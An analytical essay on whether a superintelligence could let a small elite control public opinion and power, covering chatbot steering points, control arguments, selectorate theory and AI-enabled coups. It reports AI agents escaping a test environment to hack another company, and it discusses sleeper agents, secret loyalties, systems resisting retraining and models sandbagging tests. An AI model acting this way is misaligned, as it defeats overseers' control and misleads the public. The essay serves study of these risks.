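# Whether a Superintelligent AI Could Serve a Narrow Elite, and Who Would Then Control Information and Public Opinion

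## The question, its terms and how an AI system's answers can be steered

A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one, though several companies are trying. Much of the writing about such a system is about whether it would escape human control. Another concern is that, even if humans can control it, a small group in command of it could dominate political life and decide much of what everyone else reads, hears and believes.

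The usual name for that group is a narrow elite, meaning a group, such as a company's leaders or a ruler's circle, that is small enough to coordinate privately and not effectively answerable to everyone else. A cabinet in a working democracy doesn't qualify because voters can dismiss it, and neither do the shareholders of a large company, who answer to no electorate but are far too numerous to coordinate privately.

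A narrow elite's hold on opinion would run through AI intermediaries, which are AI systems that stand between people and information by answering, summarising, ranking or writing for them. A chatbot that answers a question about an election is one, and so is the program that orders a social media feed. These already exist, and people already put questions about the news to them. Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), puts the users of OpenAI's products at around one billion. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in the field; OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT.)

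### Three outcomes

To control a superintelligence is to be able to change what it does and make the change last. Perhaps nobody could do that, or only a few people could, or the ability might be spread among many people and institutions, each able to check the others.

On 14 September 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described the first two outcomes as the "two ways AI progress could go very badly" (Scribner, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, 2026). People could lose control of the future to AI, or one person or company could use an extraordinarily powerful AI "to impress their worldview onto everyone else". The second outcome is very close to the claim about public opinion. Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026) reports that, in the same post, Altman also mentioned a country or a laboratory gaining too much power.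 He proposed a "narrow middle path", as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* (2026). Two days earlier Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, had called for slower development, and NDTV's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Shares 2 Ways AI Progress Could Go* (2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft also opposed leaving power over AI with a handful of entities.

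These are the opinions of men who run the companies in question. They show that people well placed to act on the danger are worried about it, but they don't prove anything about how likely it is. Altman also has an interest in how people picture the good outcome. In April, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, had offered a choice between a future in which "a small handful of companies" hold power through superintelligence and one in which people hold it "in a decentralized way". He proposed to reach the second by putting general AI into as many hands as possible. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that the choice left out a range of competing providers. The objection is a good one, because a billion people can have access to the same assistant while one company decides how it answers all of them.

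Altman has since spoken in favor of competition. According to TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, he said on a podcast that the world would be better off with several competing AI efforts, and that OpenAI probably has the most users. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, he and his colleague Greg Brockman wrote that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". The same post makes the first two outcomes harder to tell apart. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports that OpenAI warned there that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that pursues what its makers intend, might be impossible to control if it were vastly beyond their understanding. If so, a narrow elite could believe it controlled a superintelligence and be mistaken.

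*Extreme power concentration*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the fullest general statement of the second danger and describes three routes to it. A group could use AI workforces to seize existing institutions, or grow rich enough to bypass them. The third route is "epistemic interference", the erosion of most people's ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interests. In an invented scenario set in the 2030s, citizens ask their personal AI advisers about a merger between two AI companies, and the advisers, which mostly run on those companies' own models, argue persuasively that the merger serves the nation. The experts whom 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which route matters most. The organisation also grants that none of the routes may lead to extreme concentration of power, since competition could keep giving everyone better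 models and laggards could catch up with the leader. The scenario illustrates the claim about public opinion but is not evidence for it. For the claim to hold, somebody must be able to bias the advisers, and the public must either fail to notice or have no alternative.

### Persuasion, propaganda, disinformation and manipulation

People often use these four words interchangeably. Suppose a city is about to vote on a rent cap.

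Persuasion is the open attempt to change someone's mind by reasons or appeals that the person can weigh. A woman is persuading her neighbour if she tells him that she is a landlord and explains why she thinks a rent cap would leave fewer flats to let. Propaganda is organised communication, true or false, meant to move mass opinion in its sponsor's interest. If the city government covers the buses for a month with photographs of real tenants and the correct sums they would save, but never mentions the landlords who plan to sell up, the campaign is propaganda even though every word is true.

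Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive people, such as a forged letter from the housing office telling tenants that polling day has moved. Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement, usually by exploiting a weakness or hiding the influence. A chatbot might remember from earlier conversations that a user dreads losing her home. If it brings up evictions whenever she mentions the vote, it is manipulating her, even if everything it says is true.

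The categories overlap, since propagandists have often used disinformation, but they call for different defences. A fact-checker would catch the forged letter but could pass everything else in these examples. This is a problem because the simplest thing to alter in a chatbot's answer is its slant, a consistent tilt of selection, framing or tone towards one side, with or without false statements.

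### Who builds the most capable systems

In late 2026, the most capable AI systems are large language models. They produce text by predicting it piece by piece, and can also act as agents that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. In July, according to Infobae, OpenAI agents in training got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The companies themselves say superintelligence has not yet arrived. But *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports Anthropic CEO Amodei's concern that AI may be nearing the point at which models build more powerful successors without human involvement. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using a new top model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei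 outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

Work at this level takes very large numbers of specialised chips. Epoch AI counts them in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. These estimates are highly uncertain, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million.

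OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The developers and owners together total eight companies, all of them American.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively concluded that the five developers probably used less than half of the computing power then in operation. The newer medians add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. That is 38% of Epoch AI's reference figure of 16 million for the world, and about half of the 12 million it estimated if new chips take longer to install. The leaders' share may well grow. In a deliberately naive illustration, Epoch AI supposed that OpenAI and Anthropic begin with a fifth of the world's total and expand by a third more each year than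 the world as a whole. Within five years, they would use about 80% of it.

Open-weight models, by contrast, spread control more widely, because their makers publish the trained model itself and anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by four months since January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also reasons about a world with "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI. A four-month gap matters more when progress is faster. If AI systems began to improve one another quickly, the best closed models could become far more capable than the best open ones while only four months ahead.

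Chips also do not translate directly into influence over opinion. A company with vast computing power may have few readers, while a modest model in a popular app can reach a large audience. Understanding that influence requires looking at how an AI system produces its answers.

### One question, five places to change the answer

A week before a vote on a rent cap, a tenant asks a chatbot, "Would the rent cap make housing here more affordable?" Someone can alter the answer at five points between the developer's first collection of text and the reply on her screen.

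The earliest point at which answers can be steered is pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict very large amounts of text. If most of that text discusses rent caps in terms of shortage, and little of it in terms of security, the model's unprompted answer will tend to lean the same way. The developer chooses and cleans the collection, but anyone who publishes in bulk, including governments and newspapers, writes part of it. A developer that later wants to change the collection's influence has to train a new model, which for a leading model takes months and costs at least tens of millions of dollars. An outsider pays only for producing the text, but then has to wait and hope that the next model absorbs it. Developers of the leading models seldom publish the whole collection, so outside researchers have to work from public archives of the web and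 guess at the rest. Pretraining is also an imprecise way to steer answers, because nobody can be sure how a given million pages will affect the answer to one question about rent.

Post-training, the later training that shapes how a model answers and what it refuses, is easier to steer than pretraining. In its most common form, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model towards the preferred ones. If the written guidelines for those comparisons favour answers that open with the costs of regulation, then after enough comparisons the model will open that way for the tenant, and for anyone who asks about minimum wages or pollution limits. The developer controls post-training, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also train it further. This costs a small fraction of what pretraining does, and one skilled person may be able to give an open model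 a narrow slant. Some companies publish the principles they say they train towards, but outsiders cannot inspect the training itself. They can only ask the finished model many questions and look for a pattern.

Operators can steer a chatbot's answers through the system prompt, which requires no training. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model reads along with the tenant's question and that users usually do not see. The operator may be the developer or another business that has built a product on the developer's model. Adding one sentence, such as "When housing policy comes up, stress the risk to supply", changes the answer for every user within minutes and at almost no cost, and the operator can delete the sentence the morning after the vote. A few companies publish their system prompts, and users sometimes get a chatbot to recite one, but the public has to trust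 the company that the published copy is the one in use. Users of Musk's chatbot Grok saw sudden changes of this kind in 2025.

Many chatbots also look things up. In retrieval, the system searches for documents when a question is asked, ranks them and passes a few pages to the model as the basis for its answer. If the ranking puts a landlords' association above the city's statistics office, the model can summarise its sources accurately and still mislead the tenant. Whoever runs the search index (often a different company from the one that built the model) is a gatekeeper, someone who decides what information reaches an audience. That company can easily demote a list of websites. Outsiders can also influence the answer by writing pages designed for the search to find, and publishers can block the chatbot from using their pages. Of the five points, this one is the most open to inspection, but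 only in part, because the tenant can open the sources that the answer cites but can't see which ones were ranked too low to be used.

The last way to steer answers is an output filter, a separate program that checks a question or a draft answer and then passes, blocks or replaces it. The operator sets the filter, sometimes because a government requires it, and a crude one is little more than a list of forbidden words. If the filter blocks an answer, the tenant may get a polite message saying that the assistant does not discuss local votes. She can see this refusal and test it by asking about a rent cap in another city. If the filter substitutes a blander answer without telling her, she has no reason to suspect that a fuller one existed.

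For a narrow elite, the number of people needed to steer a chatbot's answers may matter more than the money. Slanting pretraining from outside takes a publishing operation on the scale of a state or a media group, and many people would know about it. One employee with the right access can change a system prompt. The operator also has almost sole control over the cheap, quick and reversible changes, so giving everyone access to the same chatbot does not spread that control. Rival chatbots help if people compare answers and the rivals do not all share an owner, a search index or a government's instructions.

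### The kinds of evidence

All of this describes present-day chatbots. No superintelligence exists, so nobody can watch one obey a small group or measure what a population believes after ten years of its advice. Every argument about one must therefore be inferred from something else. Theorists reason directly about such a system from premises they cannot yet test. Formal models make the premises explicit and show what follows when a ruler can choose what citizens learn. Historians can trace how control of scripture, newspapers or radio affected belief over decades, in societies where that control needed printers, priests and censors, any of whom might refuse.

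Experimenters can randomly assign people to a slanted or a neutral assistant and measure the difference in their attitudes, but they can only test existing models, and usually after minutes or days of exposure. Audits, which systematically put controlled questions to a deployed system, can detect a slant without showing who intended it or whether it changed any reader's mind. Documented cases show what owners and governments have tried, though they are biased towards attempts that were discovered. Surveys measure how many people use and trust these systems now, while alternatives are still plentiful.

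## Whether a superintelligence could obey a small group

A narrow elite could rule through a superintelligence only if three things were true. Someone would have to be able to make it follow instructions. It would have to follow the instructions of particular people, even when they conflicted with the law or with what the public wanted. And those people would have to keep directing it after they no longer understood what it was doing.

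Some critics think there will be no superintelligence to direct. The computer scientist Cal Newport writes in *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that nobody knows how to build one, or whether it is possible, and that enlarging today's language models won't be nearly enough. Amjad Masad, whose company Replit uses Anthropic's models, told the columnist Parmy Olson in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* that he expects bottlenecks that will take years to clear. They may be right, but the worry about a narrow elite would remain. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by the news site Common Dreams, also expects no superintelligence, and she sees the danger in the people who control existing software.

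### Whether anyone could control it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody, including a well-organised elite, could control a superintelligence built with anything like current methods.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from how developers make these systems. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a language model's outputs score well. Developers don't write down the model's aims, and they can't read them off the numbers afterwards. Many different aims could have produced the same high scores. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to natural selection, which favoured human ancestors who liked sweet food because sugar supplied energy. Their descendants invented sweeteners that supply almost none. A system trained to please its makers might likewise end up pursuing something that merely coincided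 with pleasing them during training.

If a weak system pursued aims its makers did not intend, it would be a nuisance, and they would retrain it. A system far more capable than its makers could foresee the retraining, and avoiding it would help the system achieve almost any aim. It might therefore behave well until nobody could stop it. The developers would have to succeed on the first attempt, having practised only on systems too weak to escape.

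The argument depends heavily on how far training misses its target and how suddenly the danger arrives. The comparison with natural selection probably makes developers' task look more hopeless than it is, because developers can, to some extent, look inside a system and plan corrections, which natural selection could not do. If capability rises in small steps, they can also learn from each system's failures before building the next. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that, however small the steps, after one of them the system could win a conflict with humans, and good behaviour before that step can't prove good behaviour after it. Their claim is hard to refute, but also hard to test, because earlier behaviour can't settle it.

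Tools for examining the inner workings of AI models are not improving as fast as the models. Researchers monitor advanced models partly by reading the reasoning that the models write out as they work. According to Business Today, OpenAI president Greg Brockman has said that this may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it out.

Some of the people responsible for keeping AI under control are pessimistic too. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. He added that the company still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that modern AI is built on, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. Hubinger's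 colleague Samuel Marks said in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that Anthropic's more senior employees are generally more worried.

Some readers took Hubinger's post for fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market flotation, though "we have no plan" is an unlikely message for attracting investors. The percentages are personal judgements and are not based on measurement. Even if they are accurate, AI would probably not wipe everyone out, and somebody might control it, so a person who accepts Hinton's estimate can still have good reason to worry about a narrow elite.

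The July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test of their hacking skills, is firmer evidence than anyone's estimate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote in *These Parchment Barriers* that the agents had built on one another's discoveries in ways their operators neither anticipated nor authorised. Sam Altman called it "obviously a terrifying incident", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ‘the world is right to be afraid’* (2026).

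So OpenAI, one of the best-equipped developers in the world, did not reliably control agents much weaker than a superintelligence. But the agents were not trying to rule anybody, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it realised they were probably responsible for the incident. The incident is weak evidence of how well developers will control their systems in five years.

Control over AI systems may well improve. Companies have a commercial reason to work on it, since few customers want an agent that breaks into other firms, and AI can help with the research. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Amodei calls that help incredibly valuable but warns that people may not be able to trust the AI's work.

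A small group might be able to seize power without full control of a superintelligence. A president who wants to stay in office after his term ends may succeed with a system that carries out most of his orders and botches the rest, if it plans his moves and handles the broadcasters well enough during the fortnight in which the courts or the army could stop him. Steering public opinion is easier still and doesn't require a superintelligence. A chatbot whose system prompt tells it to slant its answers will slant nineteen out of twenty if it follows the prompt that often.

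If the president only partly controls the AI, one botched order at the wrong moment could expose him. If he wins, he has to govern with that same system, and Yudkowsky and Soares would expect him to lose everything to it once it became capable enough. It is therefore more plausible that a president with imperfect control would try to take power than that he would keep it for long.

### Whose instructions it would follow

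If developers learn to make a superintelligence follow instructions, that still doesn't determine who gives the instructions. A method that makes a system obey a legislature would also make it obey a chief executive. The executive could arrange this openly, by making an AI workforce loyal only to its leaders, or could build a secret loyalty into the system.

One obstacle is that developers train their models to refuse some requests. A superintelligence with its own values, including respect for elections, would be a poor tool for a coup. The plotters would be in the same position as if every clerk and officer they needed respected elections and could not be bribed.

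But somebody has to choose the values, and a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was an early example of the problem. According to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us or Kill Innocent People* (2026), Anthropic refused to agree to a contract unless the US Department of Defense promised not to use its technology for autonomous killer robots or domestic mass surveillance. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, complained in March 2026 that the department depended on a provider that wanted "to insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain threat, and Anthropic sued. According to The Express Tribune (2026), governments hold that national-security systems must ultimately serve government objectives, while the companies want to keep control of certain restrictions.

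In that case, people used a contract to refuse. A model trained to refuse would apply the same limits without anyone at the company having to step in each time. The two sides disagree about whether this would have been a defence against a narrow elite or an example of one. Voters can dismiss the government but not the company, though they may never learn that the government is watching them. Reason argues that developers should train AI to be "more libertarian", but people with other political or religious views would suggest different values.

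A refusal protects the public only from orders that the people who trained the system also disliked. If those people are the narrow elite, they can leave out inconvenient refusals or train them away later. Developers already make versions of their models with few or no refusals for internal testing.

A developer could try to build a system whose values nobody can change, including the developer. That system would refuse a president's order to help cancel an election, but it would also refuse an elected parliament that voted to correct a serious mistake in those values. This is an example of the obedience dilemma, in which greater obedience makes a system a better tool for a few people, but reducing it weakens all human control over the system.

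A middle course is for the system to act as a conscientious objector, refusing to help with a coup but never resisting shutdown or retraining. People can then still correct it, but its refusal protects against a coup only while someone other than the would-be ruler controls the retraining.

A system could also be designed to obey orders strictly, but only when several independent bodies have approved them. Such a system could be very obedient and still useless to a small group, so the dilemma can be avoided, though it applies fully where one chain of command runs the system. Under shared command, somebody still has to prevent the people who run the computers from removing the arrangement. And if a president declares an emergency and claims to speak for all the bodies, the system has to judge whether his decree is lawful, which gives it back some of the discretion that strict obedience was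 supposed to remove.

Altman told the United Nations Security Council in September that developers should not train a system unless they could make a strong case that it would remain under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. He repeated his warning about concentrated power on the same occasion. Keeping a system under human control without concentrating power would require some form of shared control, which neither of his demands would create by itself.

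### A ruler and the adviser he cannot check

Suppose a ruler has a superintelligence that takes orders only from him. He asks it whether to devalue the currency. It says he should, and gives him four hundred pages of supporting analysis that neither he nor anyone he trusts can follow.

Economists would call this a principal-agent problem. It arises when one party, the principal, hands work to another, the agent, who knows more about the work and may have different aims. A homeowner who hires a roofer can't tell whether the old roof needed replacing or see what the roofer did under the new tiles. This can go wrong even if the roofer is honest, because he may have misunderstood what the homeowner wanted.

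A principal who knows less than an agent does not necessarily lose control of it. Rulers have always commanded generals and engineers who knew far more than they did, and checking work is often easier than doing it. Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026) reports that Ball wrote in September that it is almost by definition very hard to predict what something smarter than you will do. But a ruler can sometimes judge the result without having predicted the moves. He can see whether prices rose after a devaluation, but not whether another policy would have worked better or what the devaluation will do to the country in fifteen years. Much of politics depends on questions like those.

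A leader could ask a second AI to check the first one's advice. But another copy of the same system may share its faults, and the supposedly isolated agents in the Hugging Face incident communicated anyway, so he could not assume that the two were independent. A rival developer's system would be a better check, unless he had already put all the rivals out of business.

Human experts could also help examine the system, but a small illegitimate group would have a harder time getting that help than an ordinary government. A democratic government has auditors, universities and an opposition eager to find mistakes. A ruler who has seized power with a dozen associates has made enemies of many people who could have examined the system for him, and he can't let outsiders inspect it closely without revealing what he uses it for. A smaller and more secretive elite is therefore likely to have less control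 over the system.

If an elite cannot check a superintelligent system's work, it can still switch the system off as a last resort, as long as it can govern without it. An elite that can check the work but can't govern without the system is in roughly the position of a minister with a permanent civil service. The elite becomes the dependent party when it can neither check the system's work nor govern without it. This could happen gradually, as the system takes over tax collection and policing and the officials who once did that work retire.

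The system might still be serving the ruler faithfully, but he would have no good way to find out and could do nothing about it if it were not. He would learn about the country through an AI, much as the tenant learns about the rent cap from a chatbot. Outsiders might notice no change, because the ruler would still sign the decrees and the propaganda would still praise him, even if it no longer served his aims.

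OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would limit this gap by capping how far a superintelligence may exceed people. The company suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains as a measure of how well a model predicts text. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. Such a cap could let people check the adviser for longer. But skill at predicting text is at best a rough guide to whether a finance minister can follow advice about a currency, and the cap does not determine who commands the system.

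### The dispute of November 2026

People might also hand decisions to AI on purpose. On 25 November 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* reported that some employees associated with Amodei believed people will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), the examples included a slide from several years earlier describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Anthropic disputed the portrayal and said it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

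Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to attribute the idea to him. In the post that NDTV Profit reproduces, he says advocates of autocracy have promised better and faster decisions for millennia. He writes that even if they were right, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and that the argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguishes governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and has mixed views on automating those tasks. He also accuses rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

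Altman had said early that month that "people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence", and that this requirement should constrain AI progress. Business Today reports that he and Brockman strongly reject even a gradual handover. Altman says that preventing one means accounting for competitive pressure and for both accidental and deliberate transfers of control. He and Amodei therefore say nearly the same thing about who should govern.

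Amodei's denial does not refute a report about what his employees believe, though anonymous sources and an old slide don't establish company policy. His earlier writing may have contributed to the suspicion. Exame's *A IA pode ficar mais inteligente que os humanos* (2026) notes that a 2024 essay of his explored scenarios in which AI systems distribute resources by criteria derived from human values. Ball told Axios that the expectation of a handover was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", though not everyone who expects a handover wants one. Ball works for a competitor, but the distinction is useful.

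In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives only his own views, Ball describes how people could hand control to AI without anybody wanting that outcome. He imagines a company whose AI systems negotiate, invest and manufacture better than people do, even people with AI assistance. Human managers only slow the company down, so competition pushes the owners to give up control. The same pressure could weaken Amodei's distinction between tasks and government, since much of governing consists of tasks. A minister who lets AI draft the budget, rank the applications and summarise the public's letters may have nothing left to do but sign. Ball leaves open whether a few people would end up with extraordinary power or everyone would lose power together.

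Altman also doesn't specify which people he means by "people". A dozen executives firmly in control of a superintelligence would fit the word. A critic who heard Dean Ball lecture at Harvard in October raised this problem in The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*. By the critic's hostile account, Ball was prepared to restrict information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps to nationalise the industry, which the critic feared would produce a monopoly. Ball himself writes in *These Parchment Barriers* that no company or oligopoly should control the economy. But the worry applies even if the critic misunderstood Ball, because guarding a dangerous system against theft and misuse usually means giving very few people access to it, and those few would be well placed to use it for themselves.

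## Why rulers with advanced AI might need fewer supporters

A dozen people with sole access to a superintelligence would still have to get millions of others to obey them. Rulers have always needed many helpers for that, and helpers sometimes refuse. AI could make it easier for a small group to rule, mainly by doing the helpers' work.

### Why rulers have needed helpers

In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, written in France in the early 1550s, La Boétie asked why whole nations put up with one tyrant. He thought the tyrant's guards were mostly for show and that five or six favourites kept him in power. Six hundred people profit under the favourites, six thousand under the six hundred, and eventually millions have something to gain from the tyranny. Most other people obey out of habit. The first generation submits to force, La Boétie wrote, and the next obeys willingly. If enough people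 stopped obeying, he argued, the tyrant would fall without a fight.

Two centuries later the philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that the governed outnumber their governors and so are always stronger, which leaves governors with only opinion to support them. A Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". The guards had to believe that the government did them some good, or that he had a right to rule. Fear alone was not enough, because one man can physically overpower only a few others. The rest of his power depends on what people think of him, or on what they suppose others think.

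La Boétie's remedy is harder than it sounds because a ruler whom everybody hates can last for years if each person expects everyone else to obey. One soldier who refuses to fire goes to prison, but if a whole regiment refuses, the government may fall. The ruler therefore has a strong interest in keeping soldiers from finding out how many of them would refuse.

Hume argued that rulers depend on opinion because force is always on the side of the governed. That would no longer be true if a ruler had an army of robots that obeyed whoever held the right credentials. One person could then control many people by force without having to win over his guards.

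### What a smaller coalition costs

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), describes a ruler's need for support with two numbers. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone with some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. This coalition may be millions of voters in a democracy or a few hundred officers and party bosses in a dictatorship. The leader keeps its support by offering its members more than a challenger credibly could. These rewards can be private goods, such as cash and contracts, which only supporters receive, or public goods, such as clean water, which everyone receives.

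Imagine a country of 20 million people whose ruler has $10 billion a year to spend. He can give each supporter $10,000 if he needs a million of them, or $10 million if he needs only a thousand.

Suppose the ruler can either spend $1 billion a year on a water system or divide that money among his supporters. The water is worth $2,000 a year to every inhabitant, or $40 billion in all. If he has a million supporters, each would get only $1,000 in cash, so he builds the water system. If he has a thousand, each would get $1 million, so he pays them instead. The two options are equal at 500,000 supporters, when each would get $2,000 in cash. Below that number, a ruler who cares only about staying in office has no reason to provide the water, although it is worth forty times what it costs.

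A small coalition can also be more loyal. Someone who helps a challenger into office may be left out of the new ruler's lasting coalition. If the new ruler picks that coalition at random from a selectorate of 10 million, a defector's chance of a place is one in ten when the coalition has a million members and one in ten thousand when it has a thousand. Members of the smaller coalition have far more to lose by defecting and are much less likely to regain it, so the ruler can pay them much less than the whole budget and keep the difference.

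If AI replaces soldiers and clerks whose cooperation the ruler used to need, the number of supporters he needs (W) falls, and he doesn't have to share the budget with the machines. But the number of people who could help someone take power (S) may fall too. If the ruler has a thousand supporters, and only the two thousand people with access to the AI system could help anyone take power, each supporter would have an even chance of a place under a rival. The ruler would then have to pay them well, and any one of them could do him great harm. According to La Boétie, most past dictators were killed by their closest favourites.

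A nervous ruler therefore has a reason to replace the favourites too. Once he has, the theory has little left to explain, because he has nobody to pay. The theory also leaves out much of what Hume meant by opinion, since it treats supporters as people who compare offers. Some soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd however well they are paid, and a ruler who used robots instead could avoid both the wages and the risk of refusal.

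### Soldiers who would not refuse

In 2025 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-run effects of AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The paper turns this general worry into a sequence of steps. It concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. No current system comes close to doing all of this.

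Coups are rare in mature democracies because most soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be. Anyone planning a coup has to recruit people who might refuse or report him. If AI systems can do the soldiers' work and will take orders from one person, he doesn't need to recruit them. If AI systems can also do the work of officials and employees, strikes and resignations would put much less pressure on him after the coup.

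Someone plotting a coup would not have to automate the whole army. Forethought points out that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, and sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. These figures show how small an attacking force can be, but they are a poor guide to how much support a coup needs, because thousands of other soldiers could have stopped those sixty troops and didn't. A plotter with robots would still have to defeat the remaining human soldiers, or frighten or confuse them for long enough to take power.

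The most overt way to get such robots is singular loyalty, where an AI workforce obeys particular leaders instead of the law or institutions. Forethought does not expect this by default, because military systems would get close scrutiny. In one of its scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers quickly because of tension with a rival power. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. When the head of state gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out. With good enough AI advice, he could also search for a legal loophole that the robots would accept but human officers would have dismissed.

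Singular loyalty can produce a coup only if the machines are capable enough, the army deploys them in large numbers, and the command structure puts one person's orders above the law. Judges, legislators and officers could see at least the last two conditions developing. In another of Forethought's scenarios, they do see the danger, but a popular president still automates the executive branch despite resignations and a media outcry, and he pressures the courts into letting him continue.

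In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations will adopt AI slowly. Even after someone invents a capability, they usually take decades to put it to use because people have to change how they work, and adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Electricity took nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station to clearly raise factory productivity, partly because owners had to redesign their factories around it. An army would have to rebuild its training, supply and law around robots, and its officers would have good reasons to delay.

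The objection that AI will be adopted slowly is strong against any scenario in which a democracy suddenly automates its army. It is weaker when war seems close, because armies that fear defeat accept risks they would otherwise refuse. A ruler can also choose what to automate first. A palace guard, a surveillance office and a state broadcaster are much smaller than an economy, so the average speed of adoption may matter little to him. Slow adoption mainly gives other people time to object, which helps only in countries where objecting still works.

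### Loyalties that nobody can see

A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group, and it would get past people who would object. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to create one. In this scenario, he replaces his engineers with AI systems that follow his orders, then has them make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation builds the one after it. Eventually, the army's own testers approve systems that a secretly loyal AI designed, and the army buys them.

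Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. But in 2025 Forethought judged that this deception was basic and easy to discover, and that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed. Doing so takes a lot of technical work, which is currently done by people who talk to one another.

The scheme needs a company that has automated most of its own research, a loyalty that survives later training and extensive testing, and auditors who are less capable than the company or can't examine the training data and the inside of the model. Forethought concedes that detection methods will also improve. The first compromised generation is the hardest to create because other models might detect and flag the tampering, whereas later generations are built partly by systems that are already compromised. Inspecting the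 company early would do more to prevent this than inspecting the finished robots.

A secretly loyal AI system could help its master without controlling a weapon. If an opposition party used the system as an adviser, it could give slightly bad advice about where to campaign and whom to trust, and the party would probably blame itself for losing.

### A large lead, and the models a few months behind

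Exclusive access means a few people can use AI far more capable than anyone else's. This mechanism depends less than Forethought's others on which AI systems the army or civil service has adopted. The small group could use its systems to hack the army's machines, develop weapons without human staff who might leak the work, or plan a conventional takeover very well. Forethought calculates that if AI systems became as efficient as the human brain by 2030, a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies.

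Exclusive access requires one developer to get well ahead of the others and a few people inside it to escape supervision. The second condition may be easier to meet. A chief executive can ask for an unrestricted model by saying that the safeguards waste his time, and a head of state can cite national security. Many researchers now need access to the best models to do their jobs, but they won't once AI does the research. A model loyal to a few leaders could even deliberately underperform in tests so that outsiders underestimate it.

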